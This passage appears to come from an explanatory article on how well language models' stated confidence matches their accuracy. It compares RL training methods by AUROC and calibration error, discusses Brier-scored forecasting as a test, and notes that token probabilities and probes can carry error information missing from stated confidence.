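| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
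| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Reward for right answers only | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| RLCR | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Part of RL-ARC's advantage may come from a bias in its reward, whose extra terms make it optimal to report less than the true probability. For example, if both terms had a strength of 1, the best report for an answer with a 60% chance of being right would be about 48%. Lowering the confidence of a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions will make it look better calibrated, even if it learned nothing from rating its reasoning. The higher AUROC is better evidence of a real gain, because lowering every confidence by the same rule would not change it.

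### Forecasting as a test

A model may score well on trivia or exam questions because it memorised the answers from its training text. It can't have memorised the outcome of an event that took place after its training ended, so forecasting tests whether it can weigh evidence about a claim that nobody has settled yet.

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

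Good forecasters can't get this score to zero. If certain events happen 70% of the time given everything that anybody could know in advance, the best possible forecast averages 0.21. A score of 0.21 could be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, so it is hard to interpret without scores from other forecasters who answered the same questions at the same time.

Comparisons with people also depend on what the system can look up. If it can search the web, it may find the odds on a prediction market and repeat them, which shows that it can find other people's forecasts. If it finds a page written after the event, it is no longer forecasting. If the model has been trained further on past forecasting questions, a good result shows what it can learn to do, but not what pretraining alone produced.

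Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. The forum post *are language models good at making predictions* scores GPT-4 on questions such as whether Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, would post a tweet before the end of 2022. It divides about 5,000 observations into 320 groups, about 16 in each, and notes that the curves are noisy. If 16 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, the share that happens has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a group of that size is too small to show whether a forecaster who says 70% should have said 60%.

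### Information missing from the report

A model's output distribution can contain information about its errors that is missing from the probabilities it reports. This was true of the model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while the average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72. The token probabilities were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36, but they ranked the answers fairly well.

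*CalibraRL* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Accuracy tended to rise with the model's confidence, but the calibration error was 0.318 and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

The case is weaker for maths. After a model was trained for right answers on maths problems, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 and its token probabilities only 0.52. A linear probe on the model's last layer reached 0.65, so the activations contained some information about whether an answer was right. A separate model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge the written solutions reached 0.78, but it had as many parameters as the original and could have detected mistakes that the original did not represent.

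On unfamiliar datasets, none of these alternatives did well. For the model trained on HotpotQA, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60, the probe 0.53, and separate models trained to judge the answers 0.58 to 0.60. RLCR's stated confidences reached 0.68. The original model may have had information that the other methods failed to extract, but RLCR changes the whole network, so it may instead have taught the model to make estimates it had not made before.
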